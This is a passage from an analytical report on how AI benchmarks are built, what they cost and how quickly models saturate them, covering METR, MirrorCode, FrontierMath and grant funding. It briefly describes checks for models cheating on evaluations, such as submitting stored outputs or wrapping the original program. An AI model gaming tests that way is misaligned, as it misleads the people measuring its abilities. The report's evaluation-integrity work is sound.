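How hard the baseliners tried can matter too, especially if researchers want to compare models with people directly. Human success rates also fall as tasks get longer, and one alternative measure is the task length at which a model's success curve crosses the human one. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* uses this measure to put Claude Opus 4.5 at more than 800,000 years. If people with better incentives would have done about twice as well on METR's longest tasks, the same measure gives 35.9 minutes. The result changes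 so much because the two curves fall at nearly the same rate, so a modest change in the human results moves the crossing point enormously. METR's own measure is much less sensitive, but a builder who saves money on bonuses still can't be sure what level of effort the baselines represent.

### Longer tasks and human judges in version 2

Version 2 adds tasks estimated to take humans far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Kinniment and colleagues list both baselining and difficulty estimation among their methods. By the arithmetic above, two baselines for each of 50 tasks, at 320 hours per task, would take 32,000 hours and cost $10 million even if nobody failed, so it is hard to see how METR could have relied on baselines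 alone.

The new suite also has more open-ended tasks, which addresses a known weakness of the old suite, that its tasks were tidier than most real work. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear goals, limited resources or the need to coordinate with others in real time. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8. They thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. For tasks of the same length, each additional point lowered models' success rates by about 8 percentage points. However, models improved at similar rates on messy and tidy tasks, so the tidiness probably inflated the time horizons more than it distorted the trend.

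OpenAI has since reported a similar gap, according to Newsroom America. Its models do worse on real tasks that its employees assign them than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite.

When a program scores a task, METR can pay for a timed baseline once and reuse it for every later model. In one of the new open-ended tasks, models design AI evaluations and METR's researchers judge them, so METR needs expert time again for each new model. In another, models score philosophical arguments, which they still do less well than people. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

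### Why one model takes METR at least a week or two

Even with a finished suite, METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a new model. It spends most of that time on work before and after the runs.

Staff first get access to the model and learn how it behaves. If the model isn't public yet, they also have to set up access controls and debug unfamiliar software. If its weights are public, they need a hosting company that runs it correctly and keeps no data, since most of METR's tasks are private. They then try the model on a small development set, choose the software that lets it use tools and fix failures unrelated to its ability. Skipping this step could make a strong model look weak, as happened with Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench.

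The main test runs the model six times on each task, roughly 1,000 runs in total. These should take about a day, but the infrastructure breaks or a task needs repair, and staff have to restart some of the runs. They then check whether the model had a large enough token budget and whether it cheated. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff look for others by hand, and several people review the flagged runs and decide the scores.

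METR says it is trying to speed this up, but it has limited capacity and skips some releases. After its 8 May 2026 update, METR's results page still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon.

Longer tasks will probably lengthen the runs as well. If a model works four times as fast as a person, it needs 80 hours for a 320-hour task. METR can start all six runs at once, but they would still take more than three days, and any run that breaks near the end would have to start again.

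## Tasks that need no expert answer: MirrorCode and unsolved mathematics problems

METR pays people to complete its tasks, and mathematicians had to work out the answers to FrontierMath's first 350 problems and often got them wrong. Two of Epoch AI's newer evaluations avoid both steps. In MirrorCode, which Epoch AI built with METR, a model rebuilds an existing program, and the original program supplies the correct outputs. In FrontierMath: Open Problems, the problems are unsolved when they are added, but a program can check any answer a model proposes.

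### Rebuilding a program without its source code

The target of each MirrorCode task is a command-line program. The model gets the documentation, some example inputs and a copy of the program that it can run but not read. The model has no internet access. Where the documentation is vague, it can run the copy to see how the program behaves.

The verifier runs the model's version on hundreds or thousands of test inputs and compares its output with the original's, character by character. The model passes only if the outputs match on every test. The model can check its work against most of the tests while working, but Epoch AI holds back 34% of them on average, so a program that only stores the right outputs will fail. Scoring takes place on a separate system without the original program, which stops the model from submitting a wrapper around it.

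These tests check only output, so they can't reject a solution for naming a function differently, as SWE-bench's tests did. But someone still has to check that they are fair. Meta's ProgramBench uses the same design with 200 programs. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* has 50 new tasks, with extra controls for duplicated tests, poor environments, cheating and unfairness.

### Raising the difficulty with bigger programs

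Tom Adamczewski, the main engineer on MirrorCode, wanted a kind of task that builders could make harder almost without limit while keeping the same setup. On Epoch AI's podcast, he described a range from simple utilities such as dirname, which extracts a folder's name from a file path, to programs of about 100,000 lines, such as Apple's programming language Pkl. In principle, the range extends to the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines.

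Models still moved up the range faster than he had expected. He had intended MirrorCode to be very hard, but models saturated many of the early tasks before its release. When he recorded the podcast, the hardest task that a model had definitely completed was a converter for Markdown, a simple text format. The original program has about 16,000 lines of code.

*MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) reported preliminary results on 10 April, and Epoch AI presented the full evaluation in its newsletter 11 weeks later, on 26 June. The full evaluation has 25 programs, three of them private. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate at release, 56%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Every model reliably rebuilt the small programs, but none rebuilt a large one. Epoch AI estimates that the best models of a year earlier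 would have scored about 30%.

Epoch AI has since made the evaluation harder without writing new tasks. Its leaderboard uses only the 15 medium and large programs, each in two programming languages. Epoch AI also raised the budget per attempt from 1 billion tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) for most tasks at release to 10 billion, and set a seven-day limit. Scores from the two versions therefore can't be compared. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes the evaluation as not fully solved.

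The same page describes gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, which Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt in 14 hours for $251. ProgramBench would have stopped the run after six hours. The best rebuilt versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and missed one unusual case, so they failed under the strict rule, though Epoch AI considers them nearly perfect. Models typically pass at least 90% of the tests even on programs they don't finish, but a score that counts only complete successes doesn't show this.

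Epoch AI thinks gotree would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI, but this is a guess, because nobody timed a person on it. The top of that range is 8.5 times the bottom, which equals about 11 months of progress at the 3.6-month doubling time from METR's second suite. Timing one successful attempt would cost between $25,000 and $212,000 at the $312 an hour implied by the METR researcher's estimate for long baselines.

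MirrorCode's adjustable difficulty applies only to work that someone has specified exactly. The model can run a copy of the finished program to find out anything about what the software should do, and it can use the visible tests to see how much work is left. Adamczewski thinks this is why models can keep working productively for so long. Most software projects start without a finished copy or tests, so a model that can rebuild a 16,000-line program might still struggle to design one from a customer's vague request.

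Contamination is also possible, because the target programs are open-source and models have probably seen their code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorisation, and models rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of it but failed on some that did. Memorisation therefore probably doesn't explain most of the results, though Epoch AI can't rule out that it helped. Using larger programs may not reduce the risk, since the largest open-source projects are often the most widely copied.

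### Checking an answer that nobody knows

FrontierMath: Open Problems began in January 2026 as a pilot with 14 problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. Epoch AI expanded it to 50 on 31 July. Mathematicians propose problems, usually from their own research, and each contributor writes the verifier for their problem. Three mathematicians, Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik, then review the proposals for significance. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, even in the lowest of the four tiers, "Moderately Interesting", a problem must be at least ten years old and two independent teams must have worked on it. A solution in the highest tier, "Breakthrough", would be a candidate for one of the year's best results in mathematics.

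One of the pilot problems is to find a polynomial of degree 23 with whole-number coefficients whose Galois group is M23. A polynomial's Galois group is, roughly, the set of ways to rearrange its roots that leave every algebraic relation between them true. The 23 roots of a polynomial of this degree can be rearranged in about 2.6 × 10²² ways, and for almost all such polynomials the group includes all of them. M23 has only 10,200,960. It was the last of the 26 sporadic groups, a family of exceptional symmetry groups, for which nobody had found a polynomial.

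The answer is a list of 24 whole numbers, the coefficients of a polynomial, and a program can check it quickly. A standard method is to factor the polynomial modulo a prime number, which means keeping only the remainders after division by that prime. For all but a few primes, the degrees of the factors show how some rearrangement in the group moves the roots. If one factor has degree 22, the group contains a rearrangement that moves 22 roots in a single cycle. M23 has no such rearrangement, so the answer is wrong. Testing a few primes rules out most wrong polynomials, and algebra software can compute the exact group of any that remain. Finding the right polynomial is much harder, and even large, highly optimised computer searches had failed.

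Other problems are harder to check. If a problem requires a construction that works for every whole number, the verifier can't try them all. The answer must instead be an algorithm, which the verifier runs on selected numbers that have no known construction and are too large for a brute-force search. Success on those numbers is strong evidence of a general solution, but not a proof. Epoch AI tests the verifiers on easier variants with known solutions.

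### What AI has solved so far

The first problem to be solved was a conjecture about hypergraphs, networks whose links can join more than two points. Will Brian and Paul Larson posed it in 2019, and Brian had since tried several times to prove it. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* credits the solution to Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, who used GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch AI later removed the problem because it did not meet the minimum bar for significance. It would also have failed the ten-year rule, since it was only seven years old.

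In August, Epoch AI marked a second problem as solved by AI. The problem is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a grid of 1s and −1s with 668 rows and 668 columns in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. A program can check a proposed grid by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows. An Anthropic researcher reported the solution and credited three people and Claude, so Epoch AI called its decision provisional.

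A group of mathematicians working with AI solved the M23 problem that month. Epoch AI marked it as solved by humans, because one author had said it was practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. In September, Epoch AI added the label "human + AI" for problems that AI was instrumental in solving but didn't solve alone, and applied it to several. It suggests counting these as AI solutions when an analysis needs a yes or no. The verifier can confirm an answer automatically, but people still have to decide who found it, mostly from the authors' own accounts.

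Another problem in the set amounts to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions. GeekRadar reported that an internal OpenAI model disproved that conjecture in papers dated 4 December 2026. Epoch AI's version should therefore be solvable if the new construction is small enough for the verifier to handle.

### The limits of unsolved problems

No model can have memorised the answer to a problem that nobody has solved. A forgotten paper may contain most of the solution, but that is unlikely for well-known problems. Once someone publishes a solution, models can memorise it, so Epoch AI retires solved problems and doesn't report a percentage score for each model. Open Problems can therefore show that AI has reached a certain level, but it can't rank two models that have both reached it.

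Nobody knows how hard the problems are, either. In the pilot, contributors guessed how long the best-placed mathematician would need to work full time for a 50% chance of success. Their answers ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years, and they generally warned that these guesses might be no better than noise. Some problems may be impossible because the object to be found doesn't exist or is too large to check. Epoch AI puts the share at 10% to 40% (5 to 20 of the 50 problems). A model's failure on any one problem is therefore weak evidence about its ability.

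Problems that are both interesting and checkable are also hard to find. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI says that coming up with ideas for problems is the main bottleneck, and that AI doesn't help much with it. Checkability favours concrete objects over new theories, and the set leans towards combinatorics and number theory. Epoch AI has withdrawn at least five problems. Two weren't significant enough, two had verifiers that might have missed correct solutions, and one may have no solution small enough to check. One of the five, about untangling knots, was the pilot's example of a potential breakthrough.

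### Erdős problems with a fixed budget

FrontierMath Erdős is Epoch AI's attempt to use unsolved problems as an ordinary evaluation. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 of the most interesting and difficult from the 652 still open. Each model gets one attempt at each problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours. It must write its proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

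*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) allows models to be compared on the same problems. It describes companies' announcements of solved problems as "a numerator without a denominator", because companies rarely disclose how many problems their models tried. Lean also makes it possible to include problems that ask for a proof rather than an object, but writing a proof in Lean adds work that has little to do with finding the idea. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, about distances between points, the written proof was 18 pages long and the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines.

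FrontierMath Erdős was quick to build. Epoch AI finalized the set of problems in August 2026 and published scores for five models on 1 September in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Much of the work already existed. Bloom had been cataloguing the problems since 2023, and a Google project had translated 50 of the 68 statements into Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none.

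Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October. That count includes solutions by anyone, on any budget, so it isn't a score for one model. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and released results on 372 of them, 63% of which were full solutions. Those full solutions cover about 6% of the problems the model tried. If people and models kept solving the Erdős problems at the same pace, the other 51 would be solved in six to nine months, though the hardest will presumably take longer.

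Epoch AI can test later models on only the problems that were still unsolved when those models' training data ended. This keeps the comparison fair, but the set shrinks each time a problem is solved. Even famous problems may not stay unsolved. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that an Anthropic employee working with Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November.

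### Engineering, mathematicians and computing

MirrorCode had three authors: Adamczewski and David Owen of Epoch AI, and David Rein, who had earlier led the work on GPQA. Four other people contributed programs and a fifth improved the infrastructure. METR gave a grant, but Epoch AI hasn't published the size of the grant or the total development time. Adamczewski was the only very experienced engineer working mainly on the project, and he thinks three such engineers would have finished it much faster. In the cost formula from the start of this report, most of the cost moved from w, the price of writing each item, to F, the fixed cost.

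The main cost of Open Problems is still paying mathematicians, because finding the problems and writing the verifiers takes a lot of work. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, funds the project, and Epoch AI also sells access to the verifiers. As of July 2026, OpenAI was the only buyer. Unlike the solutions to the original FrontierMath, a verifier doesn't contain the answer, but a company could use one to check thousands of attempts.

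Computing has become a large expense in its own right. The MirrorCode leaderboard requires 90 runs per model, which would cost about $23,000 at gotree's price of $251 per run. One run on a large program cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days, and 90 runs at that price would cost $234,000. The builder has to pay for a new set of runs for every new model, and each test can take a week even with all the runs in parallel.

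The main run of GPT-6 Astra on the Erdős problems cost about $20,000, close to the maximum of $20,400 for 68 attempts. Epoch AI then tried again with larger budgets and different software. This raised the number of problems solved from two to five and the total cost to more than $220,000, or $44,000 per problem solved. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, so nearly all the money went on failed attempts.

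Automatic checking saves a great deal of expert time. First Proof (2026), which tests AI on research problems with unpublished solutions, instead has people grade written proofs. In October, 30 reviewers each spent two days grading five systems on ten problems, a total of 60 days of expert work for at most 50 solutions. One of those systems, GPT-6 Astra, produced its ten answers for $36.

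## How cost, building time and useful life compare

The table below compares eleven evaluations. D marks a figure the builder disclosed, E marks an outsider's estimate, and C marks a calculation from such figures. A plus sign means the evaluation was still in use in early December 2026.

| Evaluation | Work began → released | Items | Cost | Cost per item | Best score at release | Saturated or withdrawn | Useful life | Errors found later |
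|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Unknown → Nov 2023 | 198 | $100,000 for the full set (E) | At most about $500 (C) | 39% | Saturated, winter 2025 | 24 months | About 8% (E) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Unknown → Aug 2024 | 500 | $160,000–$320,000 for reviews (C) | $320–$640 (C) | 33% | OpenAI withdrew it, Feb 2026 | 18 months | At least 16% |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | Unknown → Nov 2024 | 300 | $190,000–$1.14 million (C) | $630–$3,800 (C) | 2% | Nearly saturated, June 2026 | 19 months | 43% |
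| Humanity's Last Exam | By Sept 2024 → Jan 2025 | 2,500 | $500,000 in prizes (D), rest unknown | $200 in prizes (C) | 8% | Neither | 22+ months | 15–29% |
| METR's suite, versions 1 and 1.1 | Unknown → Mar 2025 | 170, later 228 | $240,000–$790,000 for baselines (C) | $1,400–$4,600 (C) | 59-minute horizon | Unreliable above 16 hours, May 2026 | 14 months | 32% of tasks changed or removed |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Unknown → July 2025 | 50 | $375,000 in fees (C) | $7,500 in fees | About 5% | Nearly saturated, June 2026 | 11 months | 38% |
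| SWE-bench Pro, public tasks | Unknown → Sept 2025 | 731 | Unknown | Unknown | 23% | OpenAI withdrew its recommendation, July 2026 | 10 months | About 30% |
| FrontierMath: Open Problems | Unknown → Jan 2026 | 14, later 50 | Unknown | Unknown | 0%, by design | Neither | 10+ months | At least 5 problems withdrawn |
| MirrorCode | Unknown → June 2026 | 25 | Unknown | Unknown | 56% | Neither | 5+ months | Unknown |
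| FrontierMath Erdős | Unknown → Sept 2026 | 68 | Unknown | Unknown | 3% | Neither | 3+ months | Unknown |
| TheoPhysEval | Unknown → Oct 2026 | 50 | Unknown | About a day of expert time (D) | 98% | Saturated at release | None | Several, corrected before release |

Seven of these evaluations have reached the end of their useful lives, after a median of 14 months. The expensive ones didn't last longer. Tier 4 of FrontierMath cost $7,500 a problem and lasted 11 months, while GPQA cost no more than about $500 a question and lasted two years. The cost per month of useful life was roughly $4,000 for GPQA, $12,000 for SWE-bench Verified, $21,000 for the main FrontierMath set (on the middle estimate) and $34,000 for Tier 4. The Tier 4 figure includes only the writers' fees, so the gap between it and the others is wider than these numbers show.

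A low starting score didn't guarantee a long useful life either. GPT-4 initially scored 39% on GPQA, according to Akhtar and colleagues, and the best model initially scored about 5% on Tier 4.

Release date fits the pattern better. The three evaluations from 2023 and 2024 lasted 18 to 24 months, and the four later ones whose useful lives have ended lasted 14 months or less. But an evaluation released in September 2025 can't yet have lasted 18 months, so the recent ones with known lives must be short-lived. Humanity's Last Exam came out in January 2025 and has already outlasted two of the three older evaluations, perhaps partly because some of its answer keys are wrong.

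There are too few cases to separate the effect of a building method from the effect of whichever models came out next. The cases are also all well known, and typical useful lives are probably shorter, because evaluations that models solve during construction or that nobody adopts leave few records. There is almost no data for comparing lead times. The closest thing to a start date is a news report about Humanity's Last Exam, published four months before the exam was released.

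### What funders pay

Most of the costs in the table are incomplete because builders rarely publish their budgets, but funders often publish how much they give. In late 2023, Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, asked for proposals to test AI agents on realistic work. It expected to give each project $300,000 to $3 million over six months to two years. By July 2024, when it announced that the call had closed, it had awarded $25 million.

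| Recipient | What the evaluation tests | Grant | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Open Science | Evaluating, replicating and conducting research | $1,700,000 | Two years |
| Princeton University | Software engineering | $1,045,620 | Unknown |
| Stanford University | Ideas for machine-learning research | $880,000 | Two years |
| Carnegie Mellon University | Web-based tasks | $547,452 | Unknown |
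| Cambridge in America | Data science | $517,693 | Two years |

Open Philanthropy itself published the amounts for the Center for Open Science and for Princeton, where the grant is for a project led by Karthik Narasimhan, a co-author of the original SWE-bench. The other three amounts come from Longterm Wiki, an outside catalogue of grants, in its entries *Stanford University — LLM-Generated Research Ideation Benchmark*, *Carnegie Mellon University — Benchmark for Web-Based Tasks* and *Cambridge in America — Data Science Benchmark*.

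The five grants average $938,000, more than twice the middle estimate for FrontierMath's first 300 problems and about nine times the figure for GPQA. Testing agents requires working software environments as well as questions, and the grants also cover computing, but part of the difference probably comes from costs that fee-based estimates leave out. Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements* records a $70,000 grant in March 2025 for a human baseline on FrontierMath and some further testing. If that grant paid for Epoch AI's mathematics contest, about $16,000 went to the contestants and more than three quarters went to other costs.

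A grant is only a budget, and these records don't give the number of finished items, but they do give some idea of the timing. Open Philanthropy held a webinar for applicants on 29 November 2023, and Carnegie Mellon's grant dates from March 2024. A two-year project that began that month would have ended in March 2026. GPQA came out in November 2023 and had saturated by March 2026.

### What 60 evaluations show about useful life

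The study by Akhtar and colleagues covers far more evaluations but has no information on costs. They started with 61 reports by AI developers, which together used 190 evaluations, and kept mainly the text-based ones that appeared in at least five reports and had current results. They then added others, such as multilingual sets, to fill gaps.

They define an evaluation as saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level models can reach on it. In practice, their saturation index tests only the first condition, because they use the best score so far as the ceiling and the top model is always at it. They call an index of at least 0.7 high and one of at least 0.9 very high. Of the 29 evaluations that scored at least 0.7, 14 scored at least 0.9.

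Scores can still rise when the index is high. When Akhtar and colleagues collected their data, the top five models on Humanity's Last Exam were 11.4 points apart and the index was a low 0.22. In early 2026, scores appeared to stall, with seven systems on Zoom's list within 2.6 points of one another. If those were the leading systems, the same formula gives an index of at least 0.93. The top score has since risen by almost 20 points.

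Saturation was only somewhat more common among older evaluations. It affected 42.9% of those released in the previous two years and 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors when the researchers analysed all the factors together. The figure for newer evaluations matters more to a builder, because over two fifths of them had stopped separating the leading models within two years.

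The study probably understates the effect of age, because it included old evaluations only if they were still in use. Akhtar and colleagues left out BIG-Bench, for example, because it lacked recent results. They suggest that a fixed evaluation becomes less useful as developers repeatedly work to improve their scores on it. But models also improve in general, which would make a fixed set of questions easier even if no developer ever saw it, and the study's design can't separate these two explanations.

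The other consistent predictor of saturation was size, and larger evaluations were less saturated. This is partly due to the index itself, because more items mean a smaller standard error. If the top model scores 50% and the fifth-best scores 40%, the index is 0.87 for an evaluation with 50 items and 0.36 for one with 2,500. A small set of expensive expert problems can therefore count as highly saturated even when half of them remain unsolved.

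Expert-written evaluations were less saturated than others of similar age, and Akhtar and colleagues present expert curation as a source of resilience. The evidence for this is fairly weak. Crowdsourced evaluations were significantly older on average, and in their combined analysis, they highlight age and size rather than curation. Two of their examples are also doubtful. Top models had nearly perfect scores on BIG-Bench Hard by early 2025, and the study's list groups the 2019 version of ARC-AGI with a second one from 2025. All eleven evaluations in the first table relied on experts in some way, so they offer no comparison group.

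Evaluations curated by experts can still contain errors, as FrontierMath did. Of the 60 evaluations, 40 had documented quality problems, including contamination and wrong answers. Those 40 were more saturated than the rest, but they were also about 21 months older on average, which gave people more time to find the problems.

### Why privacy may still matter

Akhtar and colleagues' finding that privacy made no difference rests on only four private evaluations, too few to settle the matter. Even if none of the four had been saturated, a simple count would not have reached the usual 5% significance level, because that result would have a 7% chance of occurring if private evaluations saturate at the overall rate of 48%. Comparing the index values, as the researchers did, is somewhat more sensitive. Builders may also be more likely to keep an evaluation private when they expect developers to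 target it, which would mask any benefit of privacy.

Privacy may still add little to useful life. Tier 4 was almost entirely private and lasted 11 months. Regularly replacing questions, as Akhtar and colleagues recommend, does not guarantee a long useful life either. LiveBench updates its questions to limit contamination, yet it had an index of 0.99, with the top models' scores clustered around 79%.

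Privacy has more to do with validity, meaning whether a score measures what the builder intended. Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation can be good news, because it may mean that models have mastered the task. On a public evaluation, it may also mean that they have learned the answers, and the index would be the same in both cases. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified partly because it could no longer distinguish mastery of the task from knowledge of the answers. On Tier 4, GPT-6 Astra also solved problems whose answers OpenAI had never had, so its score there is much better evidence of ability.

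### How far ahead a builder has to aim

Open Philanthropy's 2023 call for proposals favoured evaluations whose hardest tasks would take an expert at least a few hours. By early March 2026, when a two-year project funded through that call would have been nearly finished, METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. A model with that horizon would succeed on an eight-hour task about 60% of the time, if its success rate falls with task length as gradually as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did.

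A builder therefore has to plan for the models that will exist at the end of the evaluation's useful life. If the frontier horizon is h when work starts and doubles every d months, it will be h × 2^(t/d) after t months. The evaluation comes out after the lead time L and has to last for the useful life U, so its hardest tasks must be at least as long as the horizon at the end of both:

Hardest task = h × 2^((L + U)/d)

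Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The table uses a starting task length of 40 hours, a lead time of six months, a useful life of a year and a 160-hour working month.

| | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
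|---|---|---|
| Growth during the build | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| Growth during the year of use | 3.3 times | 10 times |
| Headroom needed when work starts | 6 times | 32 times |
| Human time for the hardest task | 240 hours | 1,280 hours |
| Working time for one person | 1.5 months | 8 months |

At the faster rate, one attempt at the hardest task takes longer than the six-month build. Allowing more time makes the problem worse. With an eight-month lead time, the hardest task takes a person about 1,900 hours, or nearly 12 months. With a 12-month lead time, it takes about 4,100 hours, or just over two years.

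No lead time is long enough in this example. Let w be the hours a person works in a month and S the months of serial work other than the baseline, such as design and review. The lead time is then S plus the length of the hardest task divided by w. Substituting this into the formula above gives an equation that has a solution only if:

S + U ≤ d × log₂(w × d / (1.88 × h))

The constant 1.88 is e × ln 2. With a 40-hour horizon, the limit is 27 months if d is 7 and 10.6 months if d is 3.6. In the second case, if the other serial steps take four months, the builder can expect at most about six and a half months of useful life from the evaluation.

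Each doubling of the horizon lowers the limit by one doubling time. If the faster trend held from November 2026, the limit would reach zero in about October 2027. After that, nobody could time a person on the hardest task before models caught up with it. Builders can avoid this limit by estimating how long people would take instead of timing them, as METR already does for most of its long tasks.

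The doubling time matters most because it is in the exponent. Cutting it from 7 months to 3.6 raises the required headroom more than fivefold, and a 10% error either way around 3.6 months puts that headroom between 23 and 47 times the current horizon. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for uncertainty in human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The doubling time may also depend on which tasks the suite contains. METR (2026) found the trend somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks when METR enlarged its suite in January.

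The rate can also change after a builder has made a plan. In January 2026, Cotra expected the frontier horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, which was more than the long-run trend implied. She gave a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By November it had reached about 40 hours on METR's newer suite. A builder who relied on her central forecast would have made the hardest tasks too short by a factor of almost two.

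An error in the starting horizon changes the length of the hardest task by the same factor. The factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler found for systematic errors would put the 1,280-hour figure anywhere from about 560 to 2,900 hours. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The top is 12 times the bottom, or about 13 months of progress at the faster rate. Horizon estimates also depend more on analysis choices as a suite saturates. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, recent models' estimated horizons fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less.

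The formula also sets too low a bar for usefulness. If the hardest tasks are only as long as the final horizon, the best model will solve half of them and most of the easier ones, so the evaluation will be close to saturation. Adding tasks twice that long, of which the model might solve a third, would mean building tasks 64 times as long as the current horizon.

Finally, the formula treats human working time as the only source of difficulty, although Fithian found it to be an uneven measure of difficulty for models. Some tasks are also quick for people and hard for models. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes an informal test in which staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models the instruction manual and asked them to identify the step in which each part was first used. The best model scored around 40%, and light testing suggested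 that people need well under half an hour.

Such a test provides headroom without a 1,280-hour baseline, but it measures visual reasoning rather than the ability to complete long projects. Epoch AI argues that the old approach of text-only questions, easy grading and a few hours of expert work is obsolete, and that most replacements will take more time and money. For visual tasks, however, it thinks one person can still make an interesting evaluation in a week.

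## Whether money, parallel work and AI can speed up construction

Epoch AI's staff are fairly confident that people will keep finding ways to test new models, but others in the field doubt it. In April 2026 the METR researcher who priced the 32-hour baselines, writing in a personal capacity, argued that evaluations become more expensive with each generation of models and take so much serial work that models may saturate them before the evaluations are finished. He granted that builders could always pay for harder tasks or find cleverer ways to generate them, but he expected the situation to keep getting worse. He thought it likely that, at the current rate of progress, by mid-2027 no score on an evaluation from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous capabilities.

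The host of Epoch AI's podcast put a similar case to Greg Burnham and Tom Adamczewski, and neither accepted it. Adamczewski agreed that costs are rising but expects the benefits to rise too, because knowing what a model can do matters more when the model is powerful. If every other evaluation were saturated, he said, a team with the only unsaturated one would be in enormous demand. Burnham called the present a golden age of benchmarking. He thinks evaluations answer more questions about AI in total than they used to, though perhaps a smaller share of the questions people have. He attributes some of the pessimism to the shock of coding agents suddenly starting to work. Similar jumps came around GPT-4 and with reasoning models, and both times people came up with harder tests.

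An evaluation saturated at release may be informative, as Burnham argues, but it doesn't show what models can't do, which is what the METR researcher wants to know. A perfect score shows only a minimum level of ability. METR (2026) had this problem in June, when it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The results didn't give an upper limit on the model's abilities, and METR said it would have to develop more hard tasks to get one from testing alone.

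### Evaluation budgets and company budgets

Burnham suggested judging evaluation budgets as a percentage of AI companies' revenue, and by that standard they are very small. 0.1% of $10 billion in revenue is $10 million, more than six times the highest cost estimate for all 350 FrontierMath problems. Evaluation budgets are also very small compared with AI companies' spending. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Alphabet planned up to $205 billion of capital spending for the year, or about $23 million an hour.

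| | Amount | Equivalent in Alphabet's planned spending |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, all 350 problems, high estimate | $1.5 million | 4 minutes |
| What each main METR workstream could use in 2026 | $5 million | 13 minutes |
| Open Philanthropy's grants for testing agents | $25 million | 64 minutes |

The METR figure comes from METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

AI companies could therefore pay for much more expensive evaluations, at least for a while. The METR researcher's 100 baselines of 32 hours cost about $1 million, and at the current pace the price of frontier-length baselines grows tenfold a year. After two years, 100 baselines would cost $100 million, still under 0.1% of Alphabet's planned spending for 2026. But each baseline would take one person 3,200 hours, or 20 months of full-time work, so time would become the limit long before money did.

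It is less clear who would pay. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) treats a good evaluation as a public good, because regulators, customers and rival developers all benefit from it whether or not they helped to fund it. Suppose an evaluation is worth $10 million to all of them combined, and the builder can recover 5% of that in fees and grants. The builder will spend up to $500,000, even though the group would gain far more than it cost to spend $1 million. Adamczewski may be right that benefits rise with costs, but budgets will rise with them only if whoever pays for the work receives enough of the benefit.

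AI companies have a reason to pay for evaluations, but they may want something in return. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and received ownership of the main set and access to most of the solutions. Esposito and Zhang point out that a company whose sales depend on its scores also gains by influencing what gets measured, most simply by choosing the items. They prefer publicly funded institutes that keep the live items secret and publish everything about how those items are made and checked.

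Extra money may not have been enough for METR either. The blog post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* notes how few long tasks the organisation added between 2025 and 2026, and suggests trouble hiring people to design them as a possible reason.

### Are experts the scarce input?

Esposito and Zhang argue that hiring is the main constraint, because very few people can write items that still separate the best models, and ten thousand less expert writers can't replace a hundred who are good enough. Their paper has a formal model and some data on pay, but the two don't support the argument equally well.

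In the model, a system's score is s = q + ξ + ε/B. Here q is its true quality, ξ is a systematic bias such as contamination, ε is random noise and B is the validity of the evaluation. When B falls, the noise grows. B is a sum over the items:

B = Σ ω × φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

θ is an item's difficulty and c is the ability of the frontier models. The function φ is highest when the two are equal, so an item contributes most when it is neither too easy nor too hard. ω is the item's weight, and z is the extent to which developers or their models already know what to expect from it. As c rises, the old items contribute less and the builder needs new ones with a higher θ. This is the S-curve argument from the start of this report in different notation.

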